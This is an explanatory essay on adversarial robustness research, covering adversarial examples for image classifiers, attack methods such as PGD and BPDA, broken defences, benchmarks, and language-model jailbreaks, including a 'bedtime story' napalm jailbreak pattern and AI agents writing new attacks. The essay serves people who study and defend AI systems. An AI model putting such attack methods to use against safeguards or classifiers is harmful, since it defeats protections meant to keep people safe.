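# Adversarial robustness research and what its slow progress shows about tractability

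## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone designs its inputs to make it fail. The subject began in 2004, when researchers showed that simple statistical spam filters could misjudge messages that a sender had altered to fool them. According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs against neural networks in 2013. One of the groups coined the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, usually by a change a person would hardly notice.

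Much of the work since then has gone into image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier should not change its answer when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to care. This aim sounds modest because a five-year-old can do the same. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many proposed defences, told an audience of AI alignment researchers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress on this one small problem".

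Language models, the systems behind chatbots, brought a version of the problem that looks harder. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and users look for wordings that get round the refusal. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warned that another decade of work might again produce no meaningful progress. But from 2025 developers began adding safety classifiers, separate models that block harmful exchanges, and attacks became much harder. The UK AI Security Institute's testers still got through every system they tried, though some models and some kinds of request took far more expert time than before, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

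In 2023, before those defences appeared, some AI safety researchers rated robustness as a problem of low to medium tractability, meaning that extra effort would probably achieve little. Whether the results of research on images justified that rating depends on what researchers were trying to guarantee, what sort of attacker they were defending against, and how they measured success. The terms for describing these come from the same research.

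### A cat, and the limits on an attacker

In the talk, Carlini uses a photograph of a tabby cat that a state-of-the-art classifier labels correctly with 88% confidence. After a change that no viewer would spot, the same classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence.

Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* explains how to make such a picture. The method attacks Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and has the right one among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time. Athalye arbitrarily chose guacamole as the target category. A program adjusts the image's colour values over 100 rounds, keeping each within 2 levels of its original on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The losses it prints correspond to a probability for guacamole of about 1.5% after ten rounds, 56% after twenty and 99% after a hundred.

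A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. An attacker without limits could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of something else. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The makers of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless. Capabilities cover what the attacker may change and, in many settings, how many tries are allowed. Without a threat model, nobody could show that a claimed defence fails. Someone who fools a classifier by going outside the stated limits has learned something useful about it but has not broken the defence.

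For images, the limit is usually a maximum distance from the original. An image can be written as a list x of colour values between 0 and 1, three for each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance between x and an altered image x′ is the largest change to any single value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)². A perturbation ball of radius ε is the set of all images within distance ε of the original.

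Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences, fixed the radii that most later work uses. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the radii are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 radius limits the combined size of all the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so with a radius of 0.5 the attacker can change every value by a little over 2 levels, or a single value by half its range.

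Researchers chose these radii to be small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. Carlini and colleagues concede that the radii do not describe real attackers well, but argue that a model that fails inside such a small ball will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions, so robustness in the ball is necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers usually classify attackers as white-box or black-box, depending on what they know. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and knows how any defence works. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. Black-box attacks still work, either by probing the model's answers or by building an adversarial example on a substitute model and using it on the target. Image researchers mostly test in the white-box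 setting, partly because a defence that survives there also survives black-box attackers, and partly because of an old principle from cryptography that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the one used failed. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that no allowed change alters the model's correct answer.

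Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack fools it on 30 of those 90, and a proof shows that no allowed attack can fool it on 40 of the remaining 60. Its clean accuracy is 90%, its robust accuracy is 60% and its certified accuracy is 40%, so its true worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound, arguing that proofs often greatly understate robustness.

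### How to search for a worst case

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means changing its weights θ so as to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the image so as to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step, for the ℓ∞ ball, as

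xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and move every value by α in that direction.
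4. Project. For the ℓ∞ ball this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and to the range that a valid image allows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then begin again from other random points and keep the worst image found.

With ε at 8 levels and α at 2, a colour value that starts at 100 and always gets a plus sign goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, like Athalye with the guacamole, raises the probability of that label instead. The method can also be adapted to other conditions. Athalye's first cat image no longer fooled the network when rotated by 22.5 degrees, so he averaged the gradient over random rotations, allowed changes of 8 levels, and obtained an image that the network classified as guacamole even when rotated.

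PGD is not guaranteed to find the true worst case, so the argument for trusting it is experimental. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, even though the runs ended far apart in the ball. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used attack of its type.

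PGD needs a gradient that leads it toward adversarial examples. A defence can scramble the gradient without removing those examples. PGD then fails, but a different attack may succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on adaptive evaluation, in which the tester designs attacks with full knowledge of the defence and tries hard to break it.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some are strings of near-gibberish that a program found by search. Others are ordinary prose, such as a request for a napalm recipe that the user says their mother used to read aloud at bedtime. Unlike an altered image, a jailbreak has no original to stay close to, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

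A jailbreak may work on one question and fail on the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful information. The paper focuses on novices trying to make, for example, a chemical weapon. They need help with many separate steps and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a few lucky responses are of limited use to them. The AI Security Institute uses the term a little more loosely, for techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories.

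Sharma and colleagues' goal also requires a safeguard to add little computation or delay and to keep false refusals (harmless requests that it blocks) rare. The property to guarantee, the threat model and the measure of success together make up a problem formulation. Stopping universal jailbreaks within these limits on computation, delay and false refusals is a much narrower formulation than stopping every jailbreak.

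### Tractability, and three meanings of "intractable"

People who decide which problems deserve more researchers or money often compare them by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives career advice, calls importance "scale" and tractability "solvability". As *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the method, sets them out, the factors are fractions:

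- scale: good done, divided by the percentage of the problem solved
- solvability: percentage of the problem solved, divided by the percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources, divided by the extra people or money

Multiplying scale, neglectedness and solvability cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. To score solvability, 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem a doubling of direct effort would be expected to solve. Solving all of it scores 8 points, and each tenfold drop in the fraction takes off 2, so 10% scores 6 and 0.01% scores 0. A one-in-ten chance of solving the whole problem scores the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a problem that is huge and neglected but that many scientists believe is very hard to solve.

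The score has two weaknesses that matter for robustness. First, it depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health. Second, it is a forecast, and such forecasts become less reliable over time. Coefficient Giving, which created the framework, explains in *Strategic Cause Selection* that it now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it once did, because what looks intractable in year two may be tractable by year five.

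A person who calls a problem intractable may mean that somebody has proved a solution impossible. Some theorems related to adversarial robustness sound like such proofs. Computing a network's exact robust accuracy in a perturbation ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every such network as size grows. But this theorem is about measuring robustness in the general case, and it does not rule out a robust network, or one that is easy to check. NIST observes that impossibility results for some widely used mitigations have begun to appear, and also that common machine learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers can offer. The example of the five-year-old is evidence against a general impossibility for images, but it is not conclusive, because nobody has tested a child with PGD, and Carlini and colleagues note that people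 under time pressure seem to fall for some adversarial examples.

The word may instead mean that the approaches tried so far have not worked. How well these failures predict future ones depends on how varied the attempts were and whether they shared an assumption that a later researcher could drop. One possible example is the assumption that the attacker has complete access to the model and control over every pixel. Carlini suggests in his talk that this may have been too hard a problem to pick.

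"Intractable" may also mean that solving the problem would take more time or resources than are available. A solution could exist, and researchers could even know roughly what it looks like, but it might come too late or require more resources than people would commit. The solvability score comes closest to this sense because it concerns how much progress a given amount of extra effort would produce. Slow progress directly shows only that the attempted approaches fell short. Concluding that the problem is impossible, or that solving it would take too many resources, requires a further argument.

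Six cases bear on that argument. Three are about images: the many defences proposed for image classifiers, adversarial training (which trains a network on attacked images), and certified robustness. The other three are about language models: a classifier that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built in 2022 to catch descriptions of injury; the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025; and later layered defences, such as the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes, along with outsiders' tests of such defences.

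## Thousands of papers and the image defences that failed

Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples, and most figures quoted for the size of the field come from him. He put the total at over 1,000 papers, growing by more than one a day, in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* (August 2019). Croce and colleagues cited his list for more than 3,000 papers when they described RobustBench. The total had passed 9,000 by 2024, when Carlini gave the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The list stopped in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to *New pages*, a notice from a Waseda University research group in Japan that has continued the count. The group had added 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, about eight a day, which brings the total to roughly 16,500.

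These totals include attacks as well as defences, and they cover much more than image classifiers. The August 2026 entries include papers on malware detectors, poisoned data in systems where many devices train one shared model, jailbreaks of language models, and hijacking a robot with a piece of paper. The Waseda group selects its entries with a simple classifier trained on the wording of Carlini's 13,697 entries, and its page shows every new paper that scores 40% or more. The classifier is very good at telling listed papers from unlisted ones, but a threshold that low lets in some that hardly belong. One entry, which scored 73%, is about using machine learning to detect a standard attack on web databases.

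The nearest thing to a measured split between attack and defence papers comes from Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*. They wanted a large collection of image defences to test, so they started from almost all the papers posted over ten years to the preprint server that most of the field uses, 612,495 in total, and narrowed them down:

- just over 10,000 papers that a simple classifier linked to adversarial machine learning
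- 1,652 that a language model marked as possibly about defences
- 211 that the researchers confirmed by hand as defences with public code, and as different enough from one another
- 46 that they could get to run

On these figures, at most about a sixth of the papers concern defences, since the researchers let the language model err on the side of including too many. The drop from 1,652 to 211 partly reflects missing code and partly repetition. For example, there are dozens of variants of adversarial training, and an attack on one would very probably work on the others. The last drop is weak evidence about quality. Most of the programs failed because they needed obsolete software or came without instructions, and the researchers gave each only a few hours. Still, an outsider could check at most hundreds of distinct defences.

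An earlier, rougher count suggests that defence papers made up a larger share of the field. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) counted several hundred of them, and in the same month he put the whole field at over 1,000 papers. He added that other researchers had quickly broken most of the proposed defences.

### How a defence can hide its weakness

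Many of the broken defences had looked strong because of gradient masking, which spoils the gradient that PGD follows but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classification. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to the image does not affect the output, the gradient is zero, and PGD never moves. But an attacker who may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, can push 0.52 up to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, about three times the attacker's limit.

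Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, worked out how to get round this. Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is the rounding step and f is the network behind it. Because rounding changes the image only slightly, g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs the image through g as usual to get the output, but computes the gradient as if g had done nothing:

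∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gives only an estimate of the gradient, but over many iterations the estimate is good enough to lead to adversarial examples. It works for any step in a defence that has a smooth stand-in.

Rounding is one of three ways they found that defences spoil the gradient. Some defences add randomness, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker can average it over many runs, as Athalye did to make his cat image survive rotation. Others pass the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can then rewrite the problem in other variables, or use BPDA again.

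A tester can often detect masking without knowing its cause, because it produces results that make no sense for a working attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attacker with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing inside the perturbation ball finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.
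- A larger ball does not make the attack more successful.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a major machine learning conference. All nine reported white-box robustness without a proof. The team attacked each defence under the threat model its designers had chosen. Seven defences relied on spoiled gradients, and the attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the team could not push their accuracy below the reported figures.

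One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. In their own tests, adversarial examples made on a different network lowered the 80% to 67%, which was a warning sign because a black-box attack was beating their white-box one. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps in the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The designers had trained the combined network against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

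Another team had proposed resizing and padding each image at random, and dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the choices and cut the defended model's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Testing habits improved after this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and broke every one. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, all for CIFAR-10, before and after the new attack. Each attack was limited to the size of change that the defence's designers had chosen, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

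| Defence | How it works | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the rest to zero | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Takes a majority vote of networks that each learn a different two-way split of the classes | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to make different predictions from one another | 48% | 0% |
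| Mixup inference | Averages the predictions for blends of the image with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Rejects an image if a detector for the predicted class finds it suspicious | 30% | 11% |

Most of the defences failed for mundane reasons. The ensemble diversity team had run PGD for 10 steps, each a tenth of the allowed radius, so an image could reach the limit only if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per image. A newer attack eliminated the remaining accuracy. k-Winners-Take-All deliberately spoils the gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the image and then ran ordinary PGD. The mixup defence kept most of its accuracy, but only because its designers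 had added it to adversarial training, which scored 42.5% without it.

The attacks required no new techniques, unlike those in 2018. The researchers who built the defences already had the tools to break them, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the problem was how people used those tools. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, and skipped any that they expected to fail in the same way as another. So the study is strong evidence about new kinds of defence that had passed peer review at good conferences, and weaker evidence about the average paper. They also allow that some of the ideas might help if built and tested properly.

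Carlini had expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved. In Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the study, he was most worried that they were failing in the same way as before, by making gradient descent difficult, even though many of the papers argued at length that they were not doing this. He gives three reasons:

1. Testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people with no background in security.
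2. There were too few qualified reviewers. Each of the three conferences had recently received between 50 and 100 defence papers, so some were bound to reach reviewers who could not judge them.
3. Authors had little reason to test thoroughly. Someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

He also thought reviewers were encouraging the wrong kind of paper. Authors could get a defence accepted only by claiming it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, while good papers about more restricted attackers never got in. If he is right, reviewers were pushing researchers away from narrower problems, which might have been easier to solve.

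### Sabre

Four years later the same thing happened at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. Its 2024 programme included Sabre, a defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras that filters noise out of an image before a network classifies it. They reported that a CIFAR-10 model with Sabre kept about 93% accuracy under PGD.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points to results in the defence paper that could not be right. One was an accuracy of about 93% against an attacker who could change every value by 0.5. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so such an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which nobody can classify. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under the PGD attack. To argue that reviewers should have noticed, Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist for robustness tests and a screenshot of the paper,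 and it identified both problems.

He then broke four successive versions of the code, each with a tiny edit:

1. The original code replaced the gradient of the filter with a rough estimate, although the filter already had a usable gradient. When Carlini removed the replacement, accuracy fell to 0%.
2. The authors added a rounding step that the paper had not described. A bug made its gradient point away from adversarial examples. Carlini used BPDA on the rounding and got 0% again, on a model that he had trained himself because the authors had not supplied one.
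3. The authors released their own model, with a different rounding step whose gradient was zero everywhere. Carlini switched the step off while searching for adversarial examples, switched it back on for the test, and got 0%.
4. The authors removed all the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size to make it go the other way. Accuracy fell to 4%.

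He showed the last of these edits in his 2024 talk, where a model with 92% clean accuracy dropped to about 5%.

The authors accepted that the first edit reduced accuracy to zero, but disputed much of the criticism. They argued that Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, which would explain why attacked inputs did better than clean ones. They agreed in principle about the grey picture, but said no particular attack was guaranteed to find it. They regarded attacks designed specifically against Sabre as outside the scope of their paper. In doing so they conceded the main point, because white-box robustness is a claim about every attack within the stated limits, including those nobody has written yet.

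Sabre also shows how one bad evaluation can spoil the next. Diallo and Patras compared it with ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from the 2020 study. They knew ME-Net had already failed but did not mention this in the paper. They also reported that attacks on adversarial training succeeded over 70% of the time on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, when the correct figure was about 11%. A reader unfamiliar with the earlier work would have thought Sabre was a huge advance on adversarial training, when adversarial training was actually more robust.

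### What standard tests changed

By 2020 researchers could no longer tell good ideas from bad ones by reading the papers. Croce and Hein argued in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that this was holding the field back. They also argued that guidelines alone had not fixed the problem, since even teams that tried to follow them got their evaluations wrong. They built AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run without tuning.

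It deals with two common causes of failure in PGD. One is the step size, which the attacker normally has to choose. AutoAttack starts with steps of twice the radius, halves them when progress stalls, and goes on from the best image found so far. The other is the loss. Networks give each class i a score zᵢ and turn the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The usual loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

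(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes.

If the network is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1, every other probability is almost 0, and the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. The network does not need to be robust for this to happen, or to have any special defence. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model on which PGD was failing and divided all its scores by a constant. This cannot change which class has the highest score, yet PGD began to work. They therefore added a second loss,

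−(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where the maximum is over the wrong classes and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient.

AutoAttack runs PGD with each of the two losses, then an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and then Square Attack, a black-box search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tried it on more than 50 models from 35 papers at leading conferences. In all but one case, a version that needs slightly more computation gave lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models, the standard version gave accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure.

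RobustBench, the public ranking, made AutoAttack its standard test. Its organisers run the test themselves instead of trusting the authors' figures, and they ask for the trained model and a public paper. They also exclude defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust. The ranking has become the most widely used benchmark in the field, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), though it doesn't include ordinary undefended models for comparison. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking, but they chose reliable results over accepting every kind of defence.

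AutoAttack is only a minimum test, as its designers said from the start. For example, it cut the robust accuracy of the k-Winners-Take-All defence from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but other attacks cut it further. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack was doing much better than the white-box attacks, which is a warning sign of masking. They restarted it 30 times and got 7.4%, and an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand reduced accuracy to almost zero. RobustBench now flags any entry on which Square Attack gains more than 0.2 points over the white-box attacks. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on some defences, such as those that detect and reject suspicious images.

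### Can software do the checking?

Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that people must design adaptive attacks by hand because, for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. That argument holds for a fixed tool such as AutoAttack, but less clearly for a language model that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

AutoAdvExBench measures whether an AI agent can break defences against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues assembled 51 working implementations from 46 papers, and added 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to attack defences. They led the agent through the steps a human expert would take: get the defence running, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and then run a full PGD attack. They counted a defence as broken if the agent cut accuracy to less than half its clean level.

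The best agent on the real defences, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. The best agent on the course exercises, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the 24 but only about one in eight of the real defences. The difference came largely from messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in it. The agents also failed against gradient masking, and the best one never worked out how to fix a gradient that pointed nowhere useful. The researchers may have simplified some of the defences, so the benchmark results are not conclusive about whether a defence works, but the agents cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence to run.

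These figures come from early-2025 models and are out of date. By March 2026 agents could do something harder, though on language models instead of image defences. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of existing white-box attacks and a script for scoring new ones, and told them to keep improving. The agents wrote attack algorithms that beat all of the more than 30 existing methods. An agent of that kind could make it routine to check a defence before publication, which would remove the shortage of reviewers that Carlini complained about in 2020, though whoever proposed the defence would still have to run the agent.

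### The best work instead of the worst

Some people object that Carlini can always find bad papers to tell stories about, and that it would be fairer to judge the field by its best research. The objection has some force. More than thirty peer-reviewed defences have turned out not to work, but they are a small part of the literature, and the people who broke them chose which ones to attack. In Croce and Hein's broader sample, roughly three-quarters of the models lost no more than 10 points. But the broken papers do show that the field made fewer serious attempts on the problem than its size suggests, so a count of 9,000 or 16,500 papers should carry less weight.

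But the best work is also much less varied than the literature as a whole. Both defences that survived in 2018 used adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues found variants of the same method, with extra data and other refinements, at the top of their ranking. Carlini answered the objection with a graph of the best accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 over time. In 2020 the line was rising steadily enough that he could imagine it reaching about 90% by 2024, but it levelled off.

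## Adversarial training on image benchmarks

Most of the progress on Carlini's graph came from adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 46% in 2017 to 75% in 2024, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of the unaltered images right, so a large gap remains, although part of it comes from the benchmark itself.

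### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image x, S is the set of allowed changes, and E is the average over images and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the network, and the outer minimum is training. If training brought this quantity close to zero, almost no allowed attack would succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Many earlier defences had targeted only particular known attacks.

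Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. The training loop is:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run PGD on each image, starting from a random point in its perturbation ball and using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss.
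5. Repeat with the next batch, for many passes through the data.

Step 4 treats the attacked image as fixed, even though changing the weights may change which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

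The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained with a faster attack, which moves every colour value by the full radius in one step, learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because separating whole perturbation balls takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD.

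Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every PGD step means running the network forwards and backwards again. Researchers working on CIFAR-10 commonly use ten steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Generalist++* (2025) cut the steps from ten to three on the larger ImageNet photographs to save computation. One-step training needs even less computation but is unreliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one-step recipe that collapsed in half its runs. With a safeguard against collapse, the recipe reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network. That beat the other fast methods, but a multi-step method did better using several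 times the computation.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against seven steps of PGD. It scored 50.0% under the same attack and 45.8% under twenty steps. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they kept more than 89% accuracy against much larger changes to the images, and they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". A year later, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 47%.

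Extra training images produced much of the later improvement. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a 2020 network trained with additional data reached 60.04%. Researchers then began to generate new training images with diffusion models, and a better diffusion model raised the record to 70.69% in 2023. Changes to the network's design the same year added only about 0.4 points.

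In the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured how the generated images affect accuracy. They trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% with real CIFAR-10 images alone to 94.4% with nine generated images for every real one, and robust accuracy rose from 56.9% to 73.8%.

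Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record-setting models were too large for their training data. Using the same training computation as the 70.69% model, they reached 71.59% by training a smaller network (79 million parameters instead of 267 million) on more images. With more computation and 500 million images, they reached 73.71%.

The next gain came from a change made after training. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an operation, added to an adversarially trained network, that blocks small variations of each internal signal around its average. With this operation, a network of the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. It was still the most robust CIFAR-10 model at this radius in *VanillaBench*, which took its models from the RobustBench ranking in July 2026.

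| Year | Robust accuracy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 45.8% | Training against PGD with a wide network (Mądry and colleagues) |
| 2020 | 60.04% | Additional training images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | Training images from a better generator |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Changes to the network's design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | A better balance of network size and data, and more computation (Bartoldson and colleagues) |
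| 2024 | 75.28% | Blocking small internal variations after training (*MeanSparse*) |
| 2025 | 74.97% | A large vision transformer and very long training (Wu and colleagues) |

The 2017 figure comes from PGD alone and the others from AutoAttack, so the improvement since 2017 is probably a little larger than it looks. The 2025 network is slightly less robust than the 2024 record but has 95.76% clean accuracy, about two points more. It is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. A smaller version reached 71.31% robust accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data. Enlarging the network added about a point, as did tripling the number of passes, and a larger network trained for 10,000 passes reached 74.97%.

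RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024. That may mean that nobody has beaten the record since, or that fewer people are trying.

### ImageNet

ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 categories instead of ten, but the standard ℓ∞ radius is half as large, at 4/255. The most robust model in *VanillaBench* combines the MeanSparse operation with a large transformer called Swin-L. It has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy.

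*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) still used four older networks as examples of the state of the art. Their robust accuracies were 42.2% for ResNet-101, 49.7% for ViT-B, 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L and 62.3% for Swin-L. All four were trained against three-step PGD, and the two most robust were by far the largest. The accuracies were measured on a sample of 1,000 images, so the small difference between 62.3% for plain Swin-L and 62.12% for the version with MeanSparse does not show that the plain version is better.

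### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust models usually compare them with earlier robust models, but *VanillaBench* compares them with ordinary classifiers, subtracting the ordinary model's clean accuracy from the robust model's. It covers 186 models and uses several reference points. The table shows the average difference from the best ordinary model on each benchmark, and from an ordinary model of the same or similar design.

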